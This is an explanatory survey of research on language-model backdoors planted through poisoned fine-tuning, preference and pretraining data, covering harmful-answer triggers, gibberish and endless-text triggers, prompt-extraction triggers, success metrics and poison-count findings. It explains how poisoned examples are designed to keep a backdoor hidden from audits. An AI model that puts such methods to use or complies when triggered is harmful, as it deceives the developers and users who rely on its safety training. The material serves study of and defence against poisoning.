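# Backdoors planted through language model fine-tuning data: gibberish triggers, harmful-answer triggers and how they compare with jailbreaks

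## What a fine-tuning backdoor is and how it is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one without access to the model by slipping altered examples into the data someone else uses to train it. This is called data poisoning. In a chat model, the planted behaviour may be useless output or compliance with requests the model would normally refuse.

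### How a chat model learns from examples

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus, much of it web text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains this model further on a smaller set of example prompts and answers. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, distinguish instruction tuning, which teaches the model to respond to requests, from preference learning, which adjusts it towards the answers that human annotators prefer. Safety training uses the same methods on examples that include harmful requests paired with refusals. A customer may then fine-tune the finished model for their own task.

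A single fine-tuning update is a small calculation. The training program takes a prompt *x* and the answer *y* that the dataset pairs with it, and computes a loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and yₜ for the t-th token of the answer. The loss is large when the model gives the supplied answer a low probability. The program then moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. This makes the supplied answer slightly more probable after that prompt. In practice, the program usually averages the loss over a batch of examples before each step. Nothing in the calculation checks whether the answer is true or safe, so the model is trained toward whatever answer the writer of the example supplied.

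Suppose a company fine-tunes a cooking assistant on English questions and answers, and an attacker adds a few questions ending in "paper lantern", each with an answer in German. These additions are poisoned examples, meaning training examples that an attacker has inserted or altered, and the rest are clean examples. The phrase is the trigger, and the switch to German is the backdoor. Training on both kinds of example pushes the model to answer in German when the phrase is present and in English otherwise, because weights that ignore the phrase fit one kind or the other badly.

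### The origin in classifiers

Backdoors are older than chat models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a particular sticker. They explain the attack by describing two networks side by side, one that recognises signs and one that only looks for the sticker, with a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network to somebody else's design, but training on poisoned examples can set the weights of a single network so that it does both jobs. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor.

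Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the rest of its training data and could only add examples. They attacked face recognition. In one demonstration the trigger was a pair of reading glasses, and the model identified different people wearing them as the same chosen person. A different pair had no such effect. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, applied the method to text. They used a trigger sentence to make a classifier misjudge film reviews, and succeeded about 95% of the time after poisoning 1% of the data.

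An attacker who backdoors a classifier chooses the target output from a fixed list of labels. A chat model writes open-ended text, so the attacker targets a kind of behaviour instead, which is harder to recognise and count.

### Two neighbouring problems

General corruption makes a model worse on most inputs, whether or not a trigger is present. For example, if someone shuffles the answers in the cooking dataset, the assistant gives everyone bad advice. Chen and colleagues distinguished backdoors from general corruption in 2017, when most earlier work on poisoning had aimed to degrade the whole system. The distinction matters in practice because an ordinary accuracy test reveals general corruption but may well miss a backdoor.

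A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model whose training data nobody has tampered with. A harmless analogue is a museum's quiz chatbot that was trained to withhold the answers but gives one when a visitor asks for it as a line in a play. The visitor exploits a weakness that was already there, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness beforehand and chooses its trigger.

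### Who can reach fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining corpora, but many people may contribute to them. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is an early, publicly documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI first asked contractors to write prompts, then for most of the project took prompts directly from outside users of its service. Contractors also wrote example answers, and *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) gives the size of the combined set as 13,000 prompts. Laboratories may work differently now, but large developers seldom disclose their data.

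*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who work on fine-tuning data. An attacker could also contribute a shared dataset. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) models such an attacker as a third-party supplier who provides a small part of the fine-tuning data and has no control over the training. Users could poison the data if a developer trains on their ratings of the model's answers, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites experiments in which poisoned feedback planted a trigger. Customers of fine-tuning services upload a dataset and get back an altered model. They control all the data in their own run, and the victim would be whoever later uses that model without knowing what went into it.

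Web text is much easier to tamper with because almost anyone can publish it, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks on later stages of training need access that arbitrary participants on the web do not have. Souly et al. call the practical feasibility of tampering with fine-tuning data "less well studied", and He et al. go further, arguing that the literature often assumes access without justifying it. Developers generate and annotate their post-training data under supervision and clean it, and a company fine-tuning on a small dataset of its own can inspect it closely. This objection is strongest when an outsider is trying to reach a large laboratory's central dataset. It is weaker when the attacker supplies the dataset or runs the fine-tuning job, or is an insider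 on a company's own data team, a case Chen et al. had already raised.

A short search of papers and press coverage up to October 2026 found no documented case of a real attacker planting a backdoor through fine-tuning data, but such cases may exist, because a successful backdoor goes unnoticed. The search did find a demonstration and a real attack of another kind. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes the demonstration, in which the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an openly downloadable model produce vulnerable code. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the attack, the Pravda network's effort to steer AI models towards Russian propaganda. That campaign uses websites and social media accounts rather than fine-tuning data.

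### Three measures

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour and the model behaves normally otherwise, so a single success rate describes it poorly. Souly and colleagues report three numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of prompts without a trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy (NTA) is the same share for prompts with a similar but wrong trigger. An attacker wants all three to be high.

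The table applies them to the cooking assistant. All the counts are invented.

| Test prompts (100 of each kind) | Answers in German | Answers in English | Measure |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| With the trigger "paper lantern" | 94 | 6 | ASR = 94% |
| With no trigger | 1 | 99 | CA = 99% |
| With the near-trigger "paper lamp" | 18 | 82 | NTA = 82% |

Judging by the first two rows, the backdoor looks nearly perfect. In the third, the model has apparently learned a looser trigger than the exact phrase, perhaps answering in German whenever "paper" appears near the end of a question. This is a problem for an attacker because ordinary users may set off the behaviour by accident. Microsoft's researchers found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The second row also serves as a baseline. If 40 of the 100 untriggered prompts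 had produced German, an ASR of 94% would be much weaker evidence that the phrase causes the behaviour.

The trigger of a harmful-answer backdoor makes a safety-trained model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so "normal" behaviour on the test prompts means refusing. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model Meta released in 2024, on harmless questions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions that contained the trigger and had compliant answers. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, reached an ASR of 96%, a CA of 100% and an NTA of 93%.

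CA counts refusals of harmful requests, so a model that refuses too much will still score very well. The same poisoned model refused 39% of a set of questions that only looked harmful, compared with 6% for the original. But a comparison model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison refused 29%, so much of the increase probably came from the fine-tuning and not from the attack. A fair test of hidden damage therefore compares the poisoned model with one that has had the same fine-tuning without the poison, and checks ordinary abilities separately.

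### Grading compliance

A simple program can tell German from English, but compliance with a harmful request is harder to judge because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. To address this problem, they built StrongREJECT, which combines 313 forbidden prompts with an automated grader.

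The grader is itself a language model. It receives the request, the answer and a rubric, writes out its reasoning, and then gives three marks: whether the answer refuses (0 or 1), how specific it is, and how convincing it is (both from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 1). The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer that does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has rescaled marks of 0.75 and 0.5, and scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other marks are. A willing answer with the lowest mark on both scales also scores 0, but a check for refusals alone would misclassify it.

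To test the grader, the same team had five people rate answers and took the median rating for each of 1,361 items. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT's rubric scored answers 0.012 too high on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases scored them 0.484 too high. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on two datasets. It also found that graders in general do worse on ambiguous answers that are not refusals, and that the choice of grader can change a study's conclusions. In the version of the rubric that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, the grader must choose the higher mark when in doubt, which biases scores upward.

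In 2025, Souly and colleagues ran poisoning experiments in which GPT-4o graded each answer as compliance or refusal, using a binary version of the StrongREJECT rubric. This provides the yes or no for each prompt that an ASR requires, but it discards information about the quality of the answer. An ASR of 80% is therefore a different finding from an average StrongREJECT score of 0.8, even when both papers name StrongREJECT as the grader.

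### Poison count and poison share

There are also two common measures of an attack's size. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set, and the poison share is that number divided by the size of the set. One hundred poisoned examples make up 10% of a set of 1,000 and 0.1% of a set of 100,000. In one pass over either set, the model trains on 100 poisoned examples, but it also trains on 900 clean examples in the smaller set and 99,900 in the larger one.

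If success depended on the share, an attacker who needed 100 poisoned examples in the small set would need 10,000 in the large one, and big training sets would offer considerable protection. If it depended on the count, 100 would be enough in both, which is close to what Souly and colleagues found in October 2025. Older results are hard to use on this question because the papers don't consistently report both quantities. Chen and colleagues used 50 poisoned images, about 0.008% of their training set, at a time when much of the literature assumed shares as high as 20%. Dai and Chen report a share of 1%, which can't be converted to a count without knowing how many reviews were in the set.

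## Triggers that make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests, 2023 to 2024

Early backdoors in instruction-tuned models distorted the models' judgement rather than their refusals. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues poisoned Tk-Instruct, an open model built on Google's T5, so that it treated any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They trained it on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets of about 500 examples each, five of which contained poisoned examples, and tested it on 13 other tasks. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of the negative texts that contained the name. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

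Those poisoned examples were negative texts with positive labels, which a careful reviewer might catch. When the team used only correctly labelled examples, the misjudgement rate was 55.6% with 100 of them and 77.6% with 400. With the mislabelled examples, longer training raised the rate from 21.4% after two passes over the data to 92.8% after ten.

Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment. The error rate of the 3-billion-parameter model was more than double that of the 770-million-parameter model. But Wan and colleagues found the reverse in a second experiment, where the trigger was meant to spoil the output on any task. Accuracy fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. In that experiment, the number of poisoned examples alone could be a poor guide to the damage, because it also mattered how many training tasks they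 were spread across. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, the average drop on new tasks was 10.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. The drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points when the same number were spread over 36 tasks.

### From distorted judgements to harmful answers

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been through extensive safety training. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train it on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, at first without any trigger. To measure the effect, they wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Their main measure, the harmfulness rate, is the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning raised it from 1.8% to 91.8%.

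This damage is general, so any routine safety test would reveal it. To hide it, the team added three meaningless words to the end of each of the 100 requests and mixed in 100 harmful requests without those words, each paired with a refusal. The resulting model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the plain test instructions and 63.3% (the ASR) when the three words followed them. The poison count was 100 and the poison share 50%. The ASR would probably be higher under a looser grading rule, because answers that complied but scored a 4 did not count.

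An auditor who tested this model without knowing the trigger would have found it nearly as safe as the original. However, the attacker in this experiment wrote the whole fine-tuning set. An outsider who contributes a small part of someone else's data has a harder task, especially if it is preference data.

### Poisoning human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of preference learning. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score, to agree with the annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers. For a prompt *p*, its loss is

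L = −log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected))

where r is the score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. In the next stage, the chat model writes its own answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the chat model towards answers with higher scores, while a penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point.

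Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest annotator in this process who writes harmful prompts ending in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as better. They wanted the word to make a model answer any harmful request, including requests on topics the poisoned examples did not cover. They simulated the attack on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

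The reward model was easy to corrupt. An unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test comparisons. After training with 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5% of the data), it did so in 74.5% of comparisons without the trigger but only 42.5% with it. But the backdoor appeared in the final chat model, at both sizes, only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,130) were poisoned. Rando and Tramèr measured the backdoor in the chat models by scoring their answers to 224 test prompts with an unpoisoned reward model, so there is no ASR to compare with the 63.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

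The chat model needed ten times as much poisoned data as the reward model because, in the PPO stage, it has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it, and a model that has learned to be harmless rarely does. The dishonest annotator supplies only prompts and preferences. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker supplies the harmful answer, and training directly raises the probability of that text.

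The size of the reward also matters. If the reward model only slightly prefers the harmful answer, PPO gets a weak training signal, which the penalty for moving away from the starting model may cancel. Rando and Tramèr found that a larger poison share made the reward model's wrong preferences more confident. Because their set-up reused the same prompts in both stages, a larger share also meant that the chat model trained on more triggered prompts. At 0.5%, about one prompt in 200 contained the trigger, and nearly all the rest of the training rewarded harmless behaviour. They also suggest, without testing it, that RLHF may already tolerate a fair number of wrong labels because annotators often disagree.

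A poisoned share of 3%, below the 5% threshold, was enough when the poisoned examples all concerned one harmful topic, but the backdoor then generalised poorly to other topics. It was also enough when PPO made two passes over the prompts, though the effect was weaker than at 5%.

When Rando and Tramèr used only supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, the trigger did not work on unseen prompts and topics, and they concluded that RLHF was responsible for the generalisation. This seems to conflict with the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, in which Qi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and their trigger worked across a broad set of new instructions. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a finished assistant that could already follow almost any instruction and had learned to refuse some of them, so the poisoned examples only had to switch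 off the refusals. Rando and Tramèr started from pretrained Llama 2 models, which had to learn how to hold a conversation from the same data. Later supervised attacks on finished chat models, described below, also generalised to new requests.

### Removing the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no stage in which the model writes its own answers. Its loss for one comparison is

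L = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of y₁ relative to y₂. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. If an attacker swaps the two answers, the update favours the harmful text immediately, even if the model has not yet generated it.

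In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), DPO needed much less poisoned data than PPO only when the attacker deliberately selected which comparisons to poison. With selected comparisons, poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, was enough to plant a harmful-answer backdoor. The paper contrasts this with the 3 to 4% that earlier work had required, though Rando and Tramèr's own figure for the ordinary one-pass attack was 5%. When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the comparisons at random, DPO needed 4 to 5%, about the same as PPO.

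For the efficient version, they trained a model on the clean dataset, used it to compute the quantity inside σ for every comparison, and poisoned the comparisons with the highest values. The clean model prefers the safe answer most strongly in these comparisons, so swapping their labels creates the largest errors and therefore large updates. The table gives GPT-4's average harmfulness scores, from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B's triggered answers after five passes over the data.

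| Share of comparisons poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by the clean model's scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

Poisoning a carefully selected 0.5% of the comparisons worked as well as poisoning 4% chosen at random. To make that selection, the attacker must see the whole dataset and train a copy of the target model on it, which an ordinary annotator cannot do. The most useful comparisons to poison also differ between models. Those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which shared only 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who used one model as a stand-in for another would lose at least part of the advantage.

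Rando and Tramèr had tried poisoning the comparisons with the largest gap in harmfulness when attacking PPO, but this worked little better than poisoning random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from such targeting. This evidence suggests that removing the reward model made careful selection effective, but did not reduce the share of examples an attacker had to poison when choosing them at random.

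Discarding the training examples with the highest loss had shown some promise as a defence, but it was less effective in the same experiments. Poisoned examples often contradict what a model has learned elsewhere, so they tend to have a high loss early in training. Wan and colleagues could remove half of theirs by discarding the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss. When Pathmanathan and colleagues discarded the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss, most of the poisoned ones remained.

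### Poison share and model size in preference data

Both preference studies used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and tested a few different shares of poisoned data. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) was broader, testing 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained with DPO. One kind of trigger made the model mention a chosen brand or political subject, and the other made its answers worse on a quality such as truthfulness or helpfulness. Neither made the model answer harmful requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about harmful-answer backdoors, but they are relevant to how preference poisoning scales.

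Fu and colleagues found that the strength of the effect grew smoothly and log-linearly with the poison share, whereas Rando and Tramèr had seen a backdoor emerge rather suddenly at 5%. The two findings may be compatible, since a model trained with PPO has to produce the rewarded behaviour before it can learn it, and one trained with DPO does not. Fu and colleagues also found that the effect could spread to triggers absent from the poisoned data, the problem that near-trigger accuracy measures.

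Larger models were not reliably more resistant to the trigger. With 3% of the data poisoned, the trigger raised the rate at which Qwen 2.5 models mentioned the chosen subject by an average of 31 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 78 points at 14 billion and 54 points at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, the increase was 67 points at 7 billion and only 12 at 13 billion. The Yi 1.5 models hardly responded at either size. Differences between model families were larger than any consistent effect of size. The cause is unclear, since families differ in pretraining data, architecture and earlier fine-tuning.

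### The leak problem

Training on harmful answers tends to weaken refusals in general, so the planted behaviour leaks into ordinary use. To keep it hidden, the model has to learn a different response for each of these combinations:

| | Harmful question | Harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | Comply | Answer normally |
| No trigger | Refuse | Answer normally |

The poisoned examples teach the model only to answer harmful questions that contain the trigger. If the rest of the training data consists of harmless questions, the model can fit all of it by complying with every request, because no example requires a refusal. Adding harmful questions without the trigger, paired with refusals, rules out that solution. The data may need few examples of harmless questions with the trigger, since a model that answers harmless questions normally is unlikely to stop when a few extra words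 appear.

A deliberately simple model shows where the leak comes from. Suppose the probability of complying with a harmful question is

p = σ(a + b·t)

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The number a stands for the model's general willingness to comply and b for the trigger's additional effect. Let a start at −4 and b at 0, so that the model complies 1.8% of the time in both cases. In a poisoned example t is always 1, so each update raises a and b by the same amount. By the time triggered compliance has reached 90%, a has risen to −0.9, and the model also complies with 29% of harmful questions that have no trigger. A refusal to an untriggered question lowers a and leaves b alone. With both kinds of example in the training set, the way to fit them all is to keep a low and make b large. A real network has billions of parameters and the percentages here are only illustrative,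 but it faces the same ambiguity about which feature of the example explains the harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with no trigger, and its harmfulness rate was 91.8%. Adding refusals to that dataset lowered the rate to 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. The two kinds of example contradicted each other, and the model's behaviour ended up somewhere between them. Adding the three trigger words to the harmful requests in the mixture with 100 refusals let the model fit both kinds. Its harmfulness rate was then 4.2% without the words and 63.3% with them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reused this mixture as one of its test attacks.

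Pathmanathan and colleagues saw a similar contrast in preference data. Without a trigger, they had to poison about 25% of the comparisons to produce generally harmful behaviour, even when they chose those comparisons carefully, because the remaining ones trained the model to do the opposite. Rando and Tramèr's models stayed harmless on ordinary prompts for the same reason, with no extra effort from the attacker. Their dataset contained many harmful prompts without the trigger, with the safer answer marked as better, and these had the same effect as the paired refusals.

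Paired refusals do not always prevent a leak. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark that compares several kinds of backdoor, fine-tuned chat models on 400 triggered harmful requests with compliant answers and 400 untriggered ones with refusals. For a trigger consisting of a single made-up word, they report these rates of compliance with harmful requests:

| Model | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
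|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.1% | 35.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.1% | 36.7% | 86.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 57.9% | 89.8% |

The smaller Llama 2 model became noticeably less safe without the trigger, while the larger one did not. Mistral became safer without it, because the original model refused very little and the 400 refusals taught it to refuse more. Mistral's trigger gave an attacker little extra, since its ASR was 89.8% and the untouched model already complied with 84.5% of the same kind of request.

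The rise in the smaller Llama 2 model is also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues compare that model with the original rather than one given the same amount of harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data isn't poisoned. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Some of the apparent leak may therefore come from fine-tuning itself.

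The paired design also worked on a somewhat newer model. As described earlier, Souly and colleagues used it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2025 and obtained a high ASR with almost no loss of refusals. The other results in this section come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

### Counts and percentages before 2025

Li and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned examples. With the made-up word as the trigger, the ASR was 82.71% at 100 examples, 86.84% at 200, 87.25% at 300 and 87.88% at 400. The first 100 examples therefore produced most of the effect. They tested on 120 held-out requests, so each request counts for about 0.8 percentage points, and the gain from 200 to 400 examples is roughly one more harmful answer.

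The flattening was less clear for other triggers. With a phrase giving the current year, the ASR rose at every step, from 85.50% to 94.85%, and with a phrase naming a topic it rose from 81.20% to 89.47%. But in the benchmark's main results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the year phrase reached only 82.83% with 400 poisoned examples, 12 points below the figure in this comparison. If both numbers describe the same model, the difference between runs is larger than either increase. If the 400 refusals were kept throughout, the poison share rose from 20% to 50% along with the count, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

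This was a common limitation. The table compares the counts and shares in the main experiments. Figures that had to be calculated are approximate.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Training set | Poison share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wan and colleagues | Positive judgements | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Qi and colleagues | Harmful answers | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers, PPO | 2,130 | 42,500 | 5% |
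| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers, DPO with selected examples | 212 | 42,500 | 0.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Harmful answers | 400 | 800 | 50% |

The shares differ by a factor of 100 and the counts by a factor of about 21. The models, training methods and planted behaviours also differ, and the researchers did not look for the smallest number that would work in each case, so the smaller gap between the counts does not show that the count is the better guide.

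The studies of preference data reported the size of an attack mainly as a percentage, and Rando and Tramèr gave a reason for doing so. In their experiment with two passes at a 3% poisoning rate, the chat model was shown triggered prompts about 2,550 times. Its backdoor was weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5%, which showed the model triggered prompts 2,130 times. They took this to suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen in training. Two other differences between the runs could also explain the result. Seeing 1,280 prompts twice may teach a model less than seeing 2,130 different ones, and the reward model used in the 3% run was trained on fewer poisoned comparisons.

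The refusal experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo was closer in design, since Qi and colleagues held the number of harmful examples at 100 and varied the amount of other data. But the harmful examples had no trigger, and the added refusals directly contradicted them, which ordinary clean data would not do.

A researcher has to hold the number of triggered examples fixed while adding clean data to tell whether their number or their share of the training set matters. None of the results above comes from such an experiment, and percentages encouraged the assumption that an attacker needs more triggered examples to poison a larger dataset. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in October 2025.

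## Triggers that make a model produce gibberish or endless text, 2024

In the largest part of that test, Souly and colleagues used a trigger that makes a model write gibberish. 250 poisoned pretraining documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size they tried. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had introduced this kind of trigger a year earlier in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Researchers call it a denial-of-service backdoor, after the attacks that make a website unusable by flooding it with traffic.

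Researchers also use the name "denial of service" for a backdoor that makes a model keep writing until it reaches the maximum length the service allows. Gibberish is worthless to the user, though it may be short and cost the provider little. Endless text may be perfectly readable, but it wastes computing time and delays other users. Two papers from October 2024 studied these attacks. Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make models produce gibberish, while Gao, Pang and colleagues, in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, poisoned fine-tuning data to make them produce endless text.

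An attacker can also make a model that hasn't been tampered with produce endless text by using a carefully written prompt. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) lists several such methods and distinguishes them from the training-time attack of Gao and colleagues. Jailbreaks differ from harmful-answer backdoors in the same way, because they work through the prompt rather than through training.

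### Measuring gibberish

Researchers recognise gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For an answer *y* of T tokens to a prompt *x*, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The negative sum of the log probabilities is the loss that fine-tuning reduces. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.5, the average of −log p is 0.693 and the perplexity is e^0.693 = 2. If it gives each one a probability of 0.01, the average is 4.605 and the perplexity is 100. Three tokens at 0.5 and one at 0.01 give a perplexity of only 5.3, so a single rare surname does not raise a normal sentence's perplexity to the level of gibberish.

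Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means that the typical token had a probability below 1%. They took the probabilities from a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This was sensible because a poisoned model is trained to produce random characters after the trigger, so it might not assign very low probabilities to its own gibberish. Souly and colleagues instead compared the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a noticeable deterioration. Figures from the two studies are therefore not interchangeable.

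Gao and colleagues measured the length of the output to detect endless text, because perplexity can't be used to detect it. A model that has written the same word a thousand times will give the next repetition a probability close to 1. At 0.99 per token, the perplexity is 1.01, so the answer would look exceptionally normal by the gibberish test.

### Gibberish from poisoned pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They followed the published recipe for OLMo, an open model, but used 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's full training run. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, or about 100 million.

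Each poisoned document imitated a chat in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. The characters differed every time, so the model could not succeed by memorising one reply. The chats used the formats of five existing models, but not the format the finished OLMo models would use. The attacker in this scenario knows nothing about the later training, so the backdoor had to work in a format that the poisoned documents never used.

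The team then turned the models into chat assistants through supervised fine-tuning on clean datasets of helpful and safe answers, followed by DPO on the same datasets. When they added the trigger to ordinary instructions, the poisoned models answered with gibberish up to 100% of the time. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish as rarely as the unpoisoned ones. Poisoning also made no significant difference to scores on eight standard benchmarks, so neither a fluency check nor an ability test would have exposed the backdoor.

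To find out how little poisoned data was enough, the researchers repeated the pretraining with 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the tokens poisoned. The results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%, and the backdoor clearly survived the chat training at 0.001%, or about one million tokens. Every model in the study trained on 100 billion tokens, whatever its size, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together. The experiment therefore cannot show which of the two matters.

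### What survived alignment

Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours, including gibberish, in separate sets of models, poisoning 0.1% of the data for each. They called a behaviour persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages of chat training.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Measure | Result after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with perplexity above 100 | Survived, at up to 100% |
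| Repeating the text of a private prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that the model reproduces | Survived, and grew stronger with model size |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier labels unsafe | No consistent rise over unpoisoned models |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Share of comparisons in which the model prefers the attacker's choice | Survived |

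The second behaviour would let an attacker steal the confidential instructions that a company gives its chatbot. An attacker can already try this on an untampered model with a manually written request, so the team compared the trigger with such a request. The trigger did slightly worse than the request in the 604-million-parameter model and better in the larger ones. The fourth behaviour affects every user who asks about the subject, so it is not a backdoor.

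The failure of the harmful-answer trigger has more than one possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to turn what they had learned from the poison into a coherent harmful answer. After the trigger, a poisoned model often wrote something very different from what an unpoisoned one wrote, but the text was incoherent. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on the eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size. A stronger model might have given a usable answer after the same poisoning.

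The order of training may also have mattered, although the team did not test this. A model in pretraining has not yet learned to refuse, so it tends to continue a harmful request with or without a trigger. In the formula from the previous section, p = σ(a + b·t), the general willingness *a* is already high, so the model can fit the poisoned examples with little increase in *b*, the effect of the trigger. When safety training later lowers *a*, compliance falls with the trigger as well as without it. Gibberish is different because normal text almost never turns into random characters, so the model can fit the poisoned documents only by learning what the trigger does.

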